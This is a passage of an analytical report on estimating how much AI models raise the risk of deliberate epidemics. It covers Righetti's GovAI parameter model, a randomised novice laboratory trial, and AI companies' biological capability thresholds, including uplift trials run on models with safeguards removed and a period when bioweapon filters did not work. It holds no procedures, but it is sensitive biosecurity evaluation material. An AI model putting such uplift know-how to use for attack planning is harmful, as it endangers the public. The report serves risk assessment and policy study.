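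FRI has since begun asking AI models too. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard, launched in September 2026, on which several leading models forecast catastrophic risks, including biological ones, every week. Because the models don't tire, they can give separate forecasts for many death tolls, which could replace the single cut-off of 100,000 with a curve. They can also estimate how the risk would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. But their good record, like the superforecasters', comes from questions that have since been answered. They also search the web before forecasting, so they may well find the 0.3% figure, and a similar answer would add little independent support.

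## The GovAI model: from an AI test result to expected deaths

The experts in the 2025 survey gave the risk of an epidemic as a single number, which does not show the assumptions behind it. Righetti, who co-wrote *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, set out such assumptions one by one in a model for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation. The model converts an AI system's test result into expected deaths per year. It covers only individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic with a virus, and leaves out accidents, governments and larger terrorist organisations.

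### Six parameters

Righetti multiplies six numbers:

*expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × take-off × deaths per epidemic*

He estimates the first four separately for three groups of people. The brackets give 90% intervals, so he sees a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
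|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
| Laboratory success | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Operational success | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Intent, per million people per year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |
| Take-off | 20% (10–40%) | Same | Same |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | Same | Same |

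The estimate of the number of people has the strongest evidence. Righetti used US statistics on degrees and wealth, counted only people who could afford the equipment, and scaled the result up to the world.

Laboratory success is the chance that someone with a working laboratory could produce a virus about as complex as influenza. The 2025 survey implied roughly 11% for PhDs and 1% for graduates, after allowing for the many people who would give up. An earlier panel of 12 experts estimated the chance at 55% to 75% for highly skilled people and at most 5% for novices.

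Operational success means completing every step outside the laboratory, for someone who has already succeeded inside it. Loose comparisons, such as past terrorist plots, attempts to kill US presidents and high-value robberies, suggest a probability between 6% and 78%. Righetti settles on 50% for the relevant population in his text, but uses 26% for the two less skilled groups in his calculation.

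Intent is the share of people who would spend at least a month on such an attack in a given year. Past cases of people seeking biological weapons suggest about 0.01 per million. Known attempts to assassinate US presidents, which he treats as similarly rare violence, suggest about 0.1 per million. But public records may miss most attempts. They show about one incident involving the poison ricin every three years in the United States. Some experts told him the true number of people with such intentions was above ten a year.

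Take-off is the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people. Righetti puts it at about 20%, based on three rough guesses (40%, 50% and 80%) that multiply to 16%. He relied heavily on private conversations with experts for this estimate. The last parameter, deaths per epidemic, is based on natural disease.

### What a test result changes

Two test results define the main AI scenario. In the first, a hypothetical randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of graduates who can produce an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months by 10 percentage points. The control group may use AI models as good as the best of 2023, so the trial's baseline already includes some AI. In the second, expert judges give attack plans made with AI an average score of 7 out of 9, compared with 3.5 for teams with only the internet in a 2023 exercise.

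Righetti responds by raising laboratory success from 1% to 11% for graduates, from 20% to 40% for PhDs, and to 1% for everyone else. He also doubles intent in the two less skilled groups, since an easier attack might tempt more people. He leaves operational success unchanged because he assumes that AI's help with planning would be offset by the lower average ability of the extra people who got through the laboratory stage.

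Multiplying the central values for each group gives the yearly chance of an epidemic:

| Group | Without the new AI system | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.12% | 0.23% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 0.03% | 0.69% |
| Everyone else | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Total | 0.15% | 1.13% |

The totals are close to the published 0.15% and 1.05%. PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without the AI system and a fifth with it. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly able people belong to groups that rarely attempt one.

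Only about a third of the increase comes directly from the trial result, the rise from 1% to 11% among graduates. Almost half comes from the doubling of intent, which no laboratory trial could measure. The rest comes from assuming that AI would also help PhDs and people without a science degree. Several of the model's reviewers considered raising intent in this scenario but decided doing so was too speculative.

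### 2,000 deaths a year, or 14,000

Righetti combined the ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each parameter from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The spread of the results gives the intervals. He also paid six subject experts and five superforecasters to read a draft and enter their own figures.

| | Without the new AI system | With it |
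|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The reviewers' increase is 6,000 deaths a year, half of Righetti's 12,000. Among the six subject experts alone, the median rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. These differences are small compared with the width of the intervals. But the reviewers saw his reasoning and numbers before they answered, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement from people working independently.

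The model's agreement with the 2025 survey also gives it only limited support. Righetti points out that his 0.15% is close to the survey's 0.3%, a figure he says he had not known, and that his may be lower because it leaves out accidents. However, several of his parameters draw on answers from the same survey. His estimate also counts epidemics with at least 10,000 deaths, while the survey asked about those with more than 100,000, and that difference alone should make his figure the higher of the two.

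### Why 0.15% of 2.5 million is not 2,000

Multiplying the two central values gives 0.15% × 2.5 million = 3,750 deaths a year, nearly twice the published figure. The figures differ because 0.15% is a median and 2.5 million is a mean.

Righetti mostly uses lognormal distributions, which have a long tail of high values. The median is the square root of the low end of the range times the high end. For deaths per epidemic, that is √(0.1 million × 10 million) = 1 million. Rare large epidemics pull the mean up to about 2.7 million, close to the 2.5 million he gives. Multiplying the medians gives 0.15% × 1 million = 1,500, which roughly agrees with the published 2,000, the median of the simulated results.

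The published 2,000 is therefore not a long-run average, which would have to include the unlikely results in which both the chance and the death toll are high. Fitting lognormal curves to the published intervals gives a rough idea of the means:

| | Without the new AI system | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean yearly chance | 0.35% | 2.6% |
| Mean deaths per epidemic | 2.7 million | 2.7 million |
| Mean deaths a year | about 9,000 | about 70,000 |

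On this reading, the AI system adds about 60,000 expected deaths a year, five times the published 12,000. The larger figure is less stable because it depends on the upper ends of guessed ranges. But comparing the model with other estimates of expected deaths requires the mean.

Righetti warned his reviewers about this problem. In his example, an epidemic has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The average is about 1.05 million deaths (he gives 1.4 million), and 96% of it comes from the least likely outcome.

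### Natural epidemics supply the death toll

Righetti compared estimates of deaths per epidemic from three of the pandemic studies described earlier. He derived 2.2 million deaths for each year of an epidemic from Marani and colleagues, and 1.5 million from Glennerster and colleagues. He assumed that an epidemic lasts two years, which brings the totals to 4.4 million and 3 million. From Fan and colleagues' influenza study, he derived about 20 million deaths per pandemic, which matches their average of 720,000 deaths a year divided by a 3.6% yearly chance of any influenza pandemic.

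Apart from the influenza study, most of the averages he calculated lie between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. When he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, they fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. He then chose his own range, describing the low end as Ebola and the high end as slightly smaller than COVID-19. The low end, 100,000 deaths, is too high for that description, since the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 killed about 11,000 people.

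Changing only the death toll, while holding the rise in the yearly chance at 0.85 percentage points (from 0.15% to 1.0%), isolates the effect of this choice. Righetti values a death at $8.75 million, in line with US government practice, so the 12,000 additional deaths he estimates come to about $100 billion a year. He treats that sum as the threshold for "severe" harm under OpenAI's safety policy.

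| Deaths per epidemic | Source of the figure | Extra deaths a year | Compared with 12,000 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | Lowest average without the largest epidemics | 3,400 | 0.3 times | $30 billion |
| 1.1 million | Highest average without the largest epidemics | 9,350 | 0.8 times | $82 billion |
| 4.5 million | Highest average with them | 38,250 | 3.2 times | $335 billion |
| 20 million | Influenza pandemics only | 170,000 | 14 times | $1.5 trillion |

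The same test results therefore put the AI system below the $100 billion line in the first two rows and well above it in the last two. Expected deaths reach 12,000 when an epidemic kills about 1.4 million people on average, which is between Righetti's median of 1 million and his mean of 2.5 million.

In an appendix he uses another figure from Marani and colleagues, 300,000 deaths for an average epidemic, which would give 2,550 extra deaths a year. The typical epidemic is smaller still, since on that study's original curve, half of the epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people a year kill fewer than about 120,000 a year.

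The damage estimate also depends on the dollar value assigned to a life. The appendix mentions $3 million as a better figure for the whole world. At that value, 12,000 deaths come to $36 billion, and it would take about 33,000 deaths to reach $100 billion. Adding Righetti's estimate of lost economic output, $0.57 million per death, makes little difference.

### Would a deliberate epidemic be milder or worse?

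The case for using natural epidemics as a baseline is that, once a disease is spreading, its death toll depends on immunity, medical care and the public response, regardless of who started it. But an attacker's choices could make the epidemic unlike a typical natural one.

Righetti says attackers may settle for whatever is easiest to produce, which would make the epidemic milder. But they are also trying to do harm, so he expects the mildest outcomes to be less likely than in nature. He assumes these two effects cancel out, without evidence that they are the same size.

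One of his reviewers thought that if scientists knew a virus's genetic sequence from the start, they could develop a vaccine even faster than they did for COVID-19. Another expected governments to respond at least as strongly to a similar virus if it appeared soon after COVID-19, and asked how it could then kill more people. Reviewers also doubted that people without advanced training could deliberately make a virus more harmful.

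The main argument for a worse epidemic is that a trained biologist could cause far more harm than a graduate. Several reviewers thought so, and one put the difference at 100 to 1,000 times. Righetti uses the same death toll for all three groups of attackers. If those reviewers are right, he underestimates the harm from PhDs relative to the other groups, and AI that mainly helped novices would add less to the average death toll than his model implies.

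Some of the reasons for expecting a mild epidemic are not reasons to lower the estimate of deaths per epidemic. The 20% already accounts for attacks that fizzle out. Deaths per epidemic applies only after 10,000 people have died, so lowering it because most releases would fail would count the same failures twice. The argument about vaccines does affect deaths per epidemic, because it concerns epidemics that are already large.

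The answer depends most on how likely one thinks the largest epidemics are. The forecasters in the 2025 survey, especially the subject experts, thought a human-caused epidemic with more than 100 million deaths was far less likely than the curve from Marani and colleagues implies. If the forecasters are right, the averages of 0.4 million to 1.1 million deaths are the better guide, and the AI system falls below the $100 billion line. But the model's laboratory test is about influenza, and the record of influenza pandemics gives by far the highest average, 20 million deaths. Anyone who thinks attackers would use something like influenza has a reason to prefer that figure, unless modern medicine or the attackers' limited choice of strains would greatly reduce the toll.

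Natural disease is a poor guide if AI helps people design something new. In Righetti's second scenario, which covers this case, AI also helps identify viruses that could cause an epidemic like COVID-19. He raises the chance of take-off from 20% to 30% and deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million, with a range up to 100 million. The yearly chance rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000. Nearly all of the increase comes from his judgement that the epidemic would be worse than the historical average.

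### The novice trial and laboratory success

Since Righetti's report, a trial by Hong and colleagues, with Righetti as a senior author, has provided some direct evidence on the laboratory parameter. The researchers randomly assigned novices, mostly undergraduates, to an internet-only group of 76 or an AI group of 77, which used models with their safety filters off. Everyone worked without human guidance in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The main outcome was completing three tasks that used harmless materials to model part of the work of producing a virus. The staff assessing the results did not know which group each participant was in.

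The AI group's success rate was 5.2%, which was 1.4 percentage points below the internet-only group's (95% interval for the difference, −9.9 to 6.9 points). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers chose a statistical model that pooled the tasks, and with it they estimated that AI made completing the core sequence 1.32 times as likely (interval, 0.69 to 2.35).

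The top of the interval for the difference, 6.9 points, is below the 10 points in Righetti's scenario. This is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not meet his laboratory threshold for novices like these. It isn't conclusive, because his test involves graduates, lasts three months and requires an actual influenza virus. The novices had less time but an easier job, since they did the tasks separately and did not have to obtain their own materials or equipment.

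The next table applies the trial's results to laboratory success among graduates and leaves every other parameter at its central value, with 2.5 million deaths per epidemic.

| Result applied | Graduates who succeed with AI | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Change in deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 0.69 (bottom of interval) | 0.69% | 0.14% | −240 |
| Ratio of 1.32 (central estimate) | 1.32% | 0.16% | +250 |
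| Ratio of 2.35 (top of interval) | 2.35% | 0.20% | +1,050 |
| Increase of 6.9 points (top of interval) | 7.9% | 0.37% | +5,400 |
| Righetti's increase of 10 points | 11% | 0.47% | +7,800 |

Reading the top of the interval as percentage points instead of a ratio gives five times as many deaths. The ratio is the more natural choice here because the trial's actual result, a drop of 1.4 points, would be impossible in a group where only 1% succeed without AI.

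The trial may be more informative about the internet-only baseline than about AI. Without AI, 6.6% of the novices finished the exercises, compared with the 1% success rate that Righetti assumes for graduates. The group had only 76 people, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. If 6.6% replaced the 1%, the yearly chance of an epidemic without the new AI system would rise from 0.15% to 0.33%, and a 1.32-fold improvement would add about 1,650 deaths a year instead of 250. Replacing the figure would go too far, because finishing separate exercises is easier than producing a virus, but the result gives some reason to think that 1% is too low.

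Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Its result makes a very large effect unlikely but is little help in telling a modest benefit from none.

The trial also does not set a limit on what later models can do. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and newer ones may make fewer errors. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More experienced users, or software that connects a model to laboratory tools, might get better results from the same models. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Experts in discussions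 summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) complained more broadly that testing is falling behind the models' abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, released new models before the eight-week trial ended.

### Which parameters matter most

One way to rank the parameters is to raise each from the bottom of its range to the top, for all three groups at once, while holding the others at their central values. The second column shows how much this changes expected deaths without the new AI system.

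| Parameter | Expected deaths rise by a factor of | What would narrow the range |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 100 | Police and intelligence records |
| Deaths per epidemic | 100 | Disease data, in part |
| Laboratory success | 13 | Trials with volunteers |
| People | 8 | Education and income statistics |
| Take-off | 4 | Disease data, in part |
| Operational success | 3 | Tests of security measures |

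Righetti reaches a similar conclusion, attributing the width of his intervals to intent among PhDs and the chance of very large epidemics. He nevertheless rates the evidence on deaths per epidemic as "high", because there is so much research on natural pandemics. The parameter is imprecise despite that research, with a fifty-fold spread between 0.4 million and 20 million deaths.

The ranking changes for the increase in expected deaths due to AI. PhDs contribute only about an eighth of that increase, so uncertainty about their intent matters less, and graduates' intent and laboratory success matter more. In the simulations, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when only graduates' laboratory success was raised to 10%, and below 33,000 when only their intent was raised to one per million. When both were raised, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year.

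Better disease data would help estimate take-off if they showed how often new outbreaks die out before they become large. They would not reduce the uncertainty about intent, and Righetti thinks only government agencies with private information could reduce it much.

Better death counts would remove only a small part of the uncertainty in deaths per epidemic. The 2022 estimates of COVID-19's toll from WHO and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation differ by 23%, which would change the additional deaths by the same percentage if COVID-19 were the only model for an attack. Leaving out epidemics above 100 million deaths lowers the highest average in the table by about three-quarters, and using only influenza pandemics raises it more than fourfold. Both changes come from choosing which past epidemics resemble an attack, and an estimator would still have to make that choice even with a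 perfect death count for every epidemic since 1600.

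## Company thresholds: what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare their models with

Righetti's model converts a test result into expected deaths, but AI companies seldom go that far when deciding how well to guard a new system. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which company policy calls for stronger safeguards, and their staff use tests to judge whether an AI model has reached one. A threshold still needs a baseline, because the help a model gives an attacker has to be measured against something else.

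The table lists the three companies' biological thresholds. OpenAI's comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it was still applying to new models in 2026. Anthropic's two come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. Google DeepMind's comes from its September 2025 framework, as Anterola and colleagues quote it.

| Threshold | Ability | Baseline | Harm |
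|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 | No amount given |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift for people with low to medium resources | Not named | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, lower | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Not named | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
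| Anthropic, upper | Replacing scarce experts in developing novel weapons | Best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to or worse than COVID-19 |

### Tools from 2021, AI from 2023

OpenAI's baseline predates ChatGPT, while the baseline for Anthropic's upper threshold includes the best models of 2023, such as GPT-4. Suppose an attacker's chance of success was 0.1% with the tools of 2021, 0.2% with the AI of 2023 and 0.5% with a new model. Success with the new model would be five times as likely as under OpenAI's baseline and 2.5 times as likely as under Anthropic's. A trial that compared the new model with today's internet could give a third ratio, because search engines now provide AI-written answers.

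Anthropic's lower threshold doesn't specify a baseline year, but the company's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 measured success against the tools of 2023. Google DeepMind's biological threshold doesn't specify a year either. Anterola and colleagues classify Google DeepMind's corresponding cyberattack threshold as a comparison with a world without generative AI.

The people in the comparison matter as much as the tools. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" (quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*), and Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example, so the lower thresholds describe roughly the same person. The upper thresholds are less alike. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that does the whole job without human intervention,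 while Google DeepMind has no second biological threshold.

### How much harm the thresholds require

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In dollar terms, the economic threshold is much higher than the threshold for deaths. At the $8.75 million per death that Righetti used, 2,000 deaths equal $17.5 billion, while $200 billion equals about 23,000 deaths. Righetti interprets "severe" as about 12,000 deaths a year, which is between those two death counts.

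OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers the size of a harm but not its probability. Every epidemic in Righetti's model kills at least 10,000 people, so all of them would count as severe. Whether an AI model reaches the High threshold then depends on how much help counts as "meaningful", and OpenAI gives no number for that. Google DeepMind's phrase "expected harm" does include probability. To apply it literally, the company would need estimates of attempts, success and deaths, and a figure for "severe scale".

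Anthropic sets the size of the harm in its upper threshold by comparison with a natural baseline, COVID-19. Until May 2026, the threshold covered weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. It now covers events with consequences "comparable to or worse than" the pandemic's, which includes many more possible epidemics. In simulations by Madhav and colleagues, natural pandemics with at least 10 million deaths are seven times as likely as those with at least 100 million, which gives a rough idea of how much broader the new threshold is.

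COVID-19 is an imprecise benchmark, however, because estimates of its death toll vary widely. An epidemic that killed 10 million people would be worse than COVID-19 by the count of reported deaths, but less than half as bad by WHO's estimate of excess deaths. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) cites a range of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, which is entirely below WHO's estimate for the first two years alone. It also cites an estimate that the pandemic did $16 trillion in total harm to the United States. The choice of death count is unlikely to decide whether a model crosses the threshold today, because that judgement depends mainly on what the model can do, but it would matter if Anthropic put numbers into the threshold.

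### The May 2025 trial

The most detailed public numbers behind any of these thresholds come from a trial that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

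| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated a ratio of up to 2.8 as keeping risk at an acceptable level. A ratio of 5 or more, or a rise of 0.8 in the raw score, would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, below the lower cut-off, and every participant made critical errors. But Anthropic considered the ratio too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold for stronger safeguards, so it released Opus 4 with them as a precaution. It released Sonnet 4 without them.

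Ho and Berg of Epoch AI, a research group, noticed that the upper cut-off is impossible to reach if a perfect plan scores 100%, because five times the control group's 25% is 125%. The alternative test has the same flaw, because 25% plus 80 points is 105%. No model could therefore have shown "significant additional risk". Anthropic may have had a control score of about 20% in mind, since both tests would then require a score of 100%, which is five times 20% and 80 points above it.

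The ratio also depends heavily on how a very small control group performed. If the group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4's score of 63% would have given a ratio of 2.8. At the ends of the control group's published range, 12% and 38%, the ratio would have been 5.3 and 1.7. A few stronger or weaker planners in the group could therefore have moved the model across both cut-offs.

Anthropic used other human baselines in the same round of tests, with different results. Opus 4 beat the average of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, as the company's previous model had. It did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below Anthropic's threshold of 27.

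Anthropic has not repeated the planning trial for its strongest models. Its February 2026 report still gives the ratio of 2.53 measured with Opus 4 as the result for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic explains that it saves the expensive trials for weaker models whose need for safeguards is in doubt, and that any model as capable as Opus 4 gets the stronger safeguards automatically. This is a reasonable way to assign safeguards, but the public can't tell how much further the ratio has risen.

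Ho and Berg argued more broadly that company tests reveal little about real attacks. Multiple-choice benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They argued that a poor score on such a test is reassuring but a good one is ambiguous, because the test leaves out practical work and access to equipment. Companies also published too little about their other tests for outsiders to check them, and rarely ran one another's tests. Four of the eight developers Ho and Berg looked at in June 2025 appeared to have published nothing about biological testing. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely right to add the safeguards, since the tests could not rule out the danger.

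OpenAI reasoned the same way about an AI agent it released in 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* reports that the company treated the system as High in biology although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the system met the definition. In practice, both companies add safeguards when they can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, without waiting for proof that it is above, so their decisions are more cautious than the wording of the thresholds suggests.

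### A fivefold rise from three starting points

Anthropic says its best estimates of real-world uplift rely on a probabilistic model, but it has not published that model, so nobody outside the company can say how many deaths a ratio of 2.8 or 5 implies. For illustration only, the next table shows the result if the full ratio multiplied the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people. The starting risks are the low, central and high values in Righetti's estimate for a world without the new AI system.

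| Yearly risk without the new AI system | Expected deaths a year | Extra deaths at 2.8 times the risk | Extra deaths at 5 times the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 500 | 900 | 2,000 |
| 0.15% | 3,750 | 6,750 | 15,000 |
| 1.4% | 35,000 | 63,000 | 140,000 |

The "acceptable" ratio adds 63,000 deaths a year at the highest baseline risk, over four times as many as the "significant" ratio adds at the central baseline risk. Limiting the ratio limits expected deaths only if the baseline risk is also limited.

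The ratio would probably not carry over in full. Anthropic calls written plans a much weaker proxy for a real attack, which also takes materials, practical skill and persistence, and says it kept similar cut-offs to be conservative. Also, the trial tested novices, who contribute little of the starting risk in Righetti's model. If AI multiplied only the risk from people without biology PhDs by five, the central row would show about 4,000 extra deaths instead of 15,000.

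### Marginal and absolute risk

A company can compare its model with a fixed point in the past or with whatever else is available at release. Anthropic tries to do both in its Risk Reports. It defines marginal risk as the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems, and absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

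The marginal risks of individual models do not add up to their total risk. Suppose the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15%, and two companies then release equally capable models that raise it to 0.45%. If either company withdrew its model, attackers would use the other and the chance would stay at 0.45%. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, although together they have tripled the risk. Anthropic's definition of absolute risk avoids this result because it is based on what would happen if every company made the same choice.

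A series of small increases can hide a large rise in a similar way. Suppose the chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people starts at 0.15%. A company then releases ten models in a row, each raising that chance by 20% over the previous model.

| Model | Risk compared with previous model | Risk compared with the start | Deaths a year added by this model | Deaths a year added since the start |
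|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 750 | 750 |
| Fifth | 1.2 times | 2.5 times | 1,560 | 5,580 |
| Tenth | 1.2 times | 6.2 times | 3,870 | 19,470 |

The sixth model would exceed a cut-off of 2.8 and the ninth a cut-off of 5 if they were measured against the fixed baseline. No model would exceed either cut-off against the moving baseline, because every release would get the same result as the first.

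Anthropic compares new models with its own recent ones. It reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance beyond Anthropic's most capable model, and in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. These comparisons let the company rely on an earlier assessment instead of starting again, which is sound if the earlier assessment was sound. Between Risk Reports, a newly released model needs a separate analysis only if it is "significantly more capable" than every model already analysed, so several small increases in capability could go without one. The policy limits how long this can continue by requiring a full report on all public models every three to six months.

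OpenAI uses a fixed 2021 baseline to decide whether a model is High, but it may take rivals into account when deciding which safeguards to require. According to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), the company could change its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. A model could then keep its High rating but have weaker safeguards.

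### The case for a moving baseline

For a decision about a single release, the moving baseline gives a better estimate of how many lives a safeguard would save. If rivals already offer models as good as the ninth in the example, withholding the tenth would prevent 3,870 expected deaths a year. The figure of 19,470 would overstate the benefit fivefold, because attackers could still use the rivals' models.

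Anthropic similarly argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Its original policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, defined the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. On this reasoning, the February 2026 version no longer makes that commitment unilaterally. Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry and a separate, less demanding list of what it will do on its own.

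Fixed baselines also become less useful over time. Researchers cannot recreate the internet of 2021 for a control group, and once every new model has passed a threshold, the threshold no longer distinguishes a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one.

The weak point of the argument is its assumption that risks from rivals are unavoidable. Anthropic defines a marginal analysis as one that allows for risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but a rival's release may be avoidable, particularly if the rival is making the same argument. A model that anyone can download is a stronger reason to move the baseline than a rival's online service, because nobody can recall a downloadable model, while the rival could still add safeguards to its service or withdraw it.

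Anthropic's policy puts some limits on the marginal risk argument. If the company judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and uses marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major part, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the report. Publishing both measures also lets readers see if absolute risk rises while marginal risk stays flat.

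### A number for cyberattacks, none for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried to replace the companies' varied wording with common minimum thresholds based on expected harm, and succeeded for cyberattacks. They started from an estimate that cybercrime without AI would cause $500 billion in damage worldwide each year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They then calculated that public access to the most capable models of mid-2026 could add about $68 billion a year. They compared this with $1 billion, a figure from state law.

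Most of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, and they left out the help that AI gives defenders. Even so, the conclusion about public access is fairly robust. The result is proportional to the baseline, so the lowest baseline would still give about $14 billion. Their proposed trigger is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, a test that anyone with the right equipment can repeat. A model would cross the threshold by completing every step at least once within a set computing budget. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

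For biology, they found the evidence too limited to set a number. A suitable test would need to leave room for better models to score higher, be accepted by several developers, and cover an attack from start to finish. No existing test does all three. Models already score close to the maximum on knowledge tests. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering the whole process, but other researchers cannot repeat them, and the results are noisy. In a separate series of trials with experts, the ratio rose from 1.82 with Opus 4 to 1.97 with Opus 4.5, just short of the company's signal of 2. The company then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. Without confidence intervals, it is unclear whether these changes are real.

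The researchers described what a biological threshold might look like once better estimates exist. Experts would estimate how much AI improves the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their answers. A model would meet the threshold if the 90th percentile of the simulated increase in the overall chance of success exceeded a set ratio, such as a doubling, and the improvement came from the practical stages that now stop most attackers.

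Such a threshold would still leave out the baseline risk, as Anthropic's cut-offs do. The cyber threshold avoids this because it could start from an amount of damage that people had tried to measure. For biology, no values are assigned to the number of attempts or the deaths per attack.

### The 2026 risk reports and the rewritten threshold

Anthropic states the conclusions of its Risk Reports in words rather than numbers. In February 2026 the company rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons "very low but not negligible", in both marginal and absolute terms. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. Its reasons included the scale of past pandemics and Righetti's report, which it cited as preliminary evidence that AI could materially raise the likelihood of an attack. It did not adopt his numbers.

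Six months later the company decided that the first of those ratings had been wrong and changed its verdict on the risk in February from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the second report, published on 14 August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not worked on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that hired them could not have screened out a malicious applicant. The company changed the rating even though it found no clearly concerning misuse after searching the conversations with a model and having staff read the most suspicious ones.

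The correction is evidence of candour, but it also shows that readers can't tell from a verbal rating how much a risk has changed. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, each additional 0.01 percentage points of yearly risk adds 250 expected deaths a year, so a move from "very low" to "low" could mean 25 more expected deaths a year or 25,000. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the same document, reports that two of the document's four risk categories moved up, neither of them above "low".

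Anthropic had meanwhile rewritten its upper threshold. The old version applied to a model that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make novel weapons. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026 the company acknowledged that many existing models already met this description if it was read literally, but said that a literal reading missed the risk it cared about. The May 2026 version applies only if a model can "functionally substitute" for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds. It therefore requires a more capable model than the old version did, although the harm required is smaller, as described above.

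The change in ability mattered more for later models. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and still judged it below the new threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called the replacement of experts a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that one. He also objected that a commitment loses its point if a company can reword it when a model comes close to the threshold. Anthropic had, however, announced beforehand that it would probably change the wording, and a threshold that many models already meet does little to distinguish them. Still, "below the upper threshold" refers to a different test in August than it did in February.

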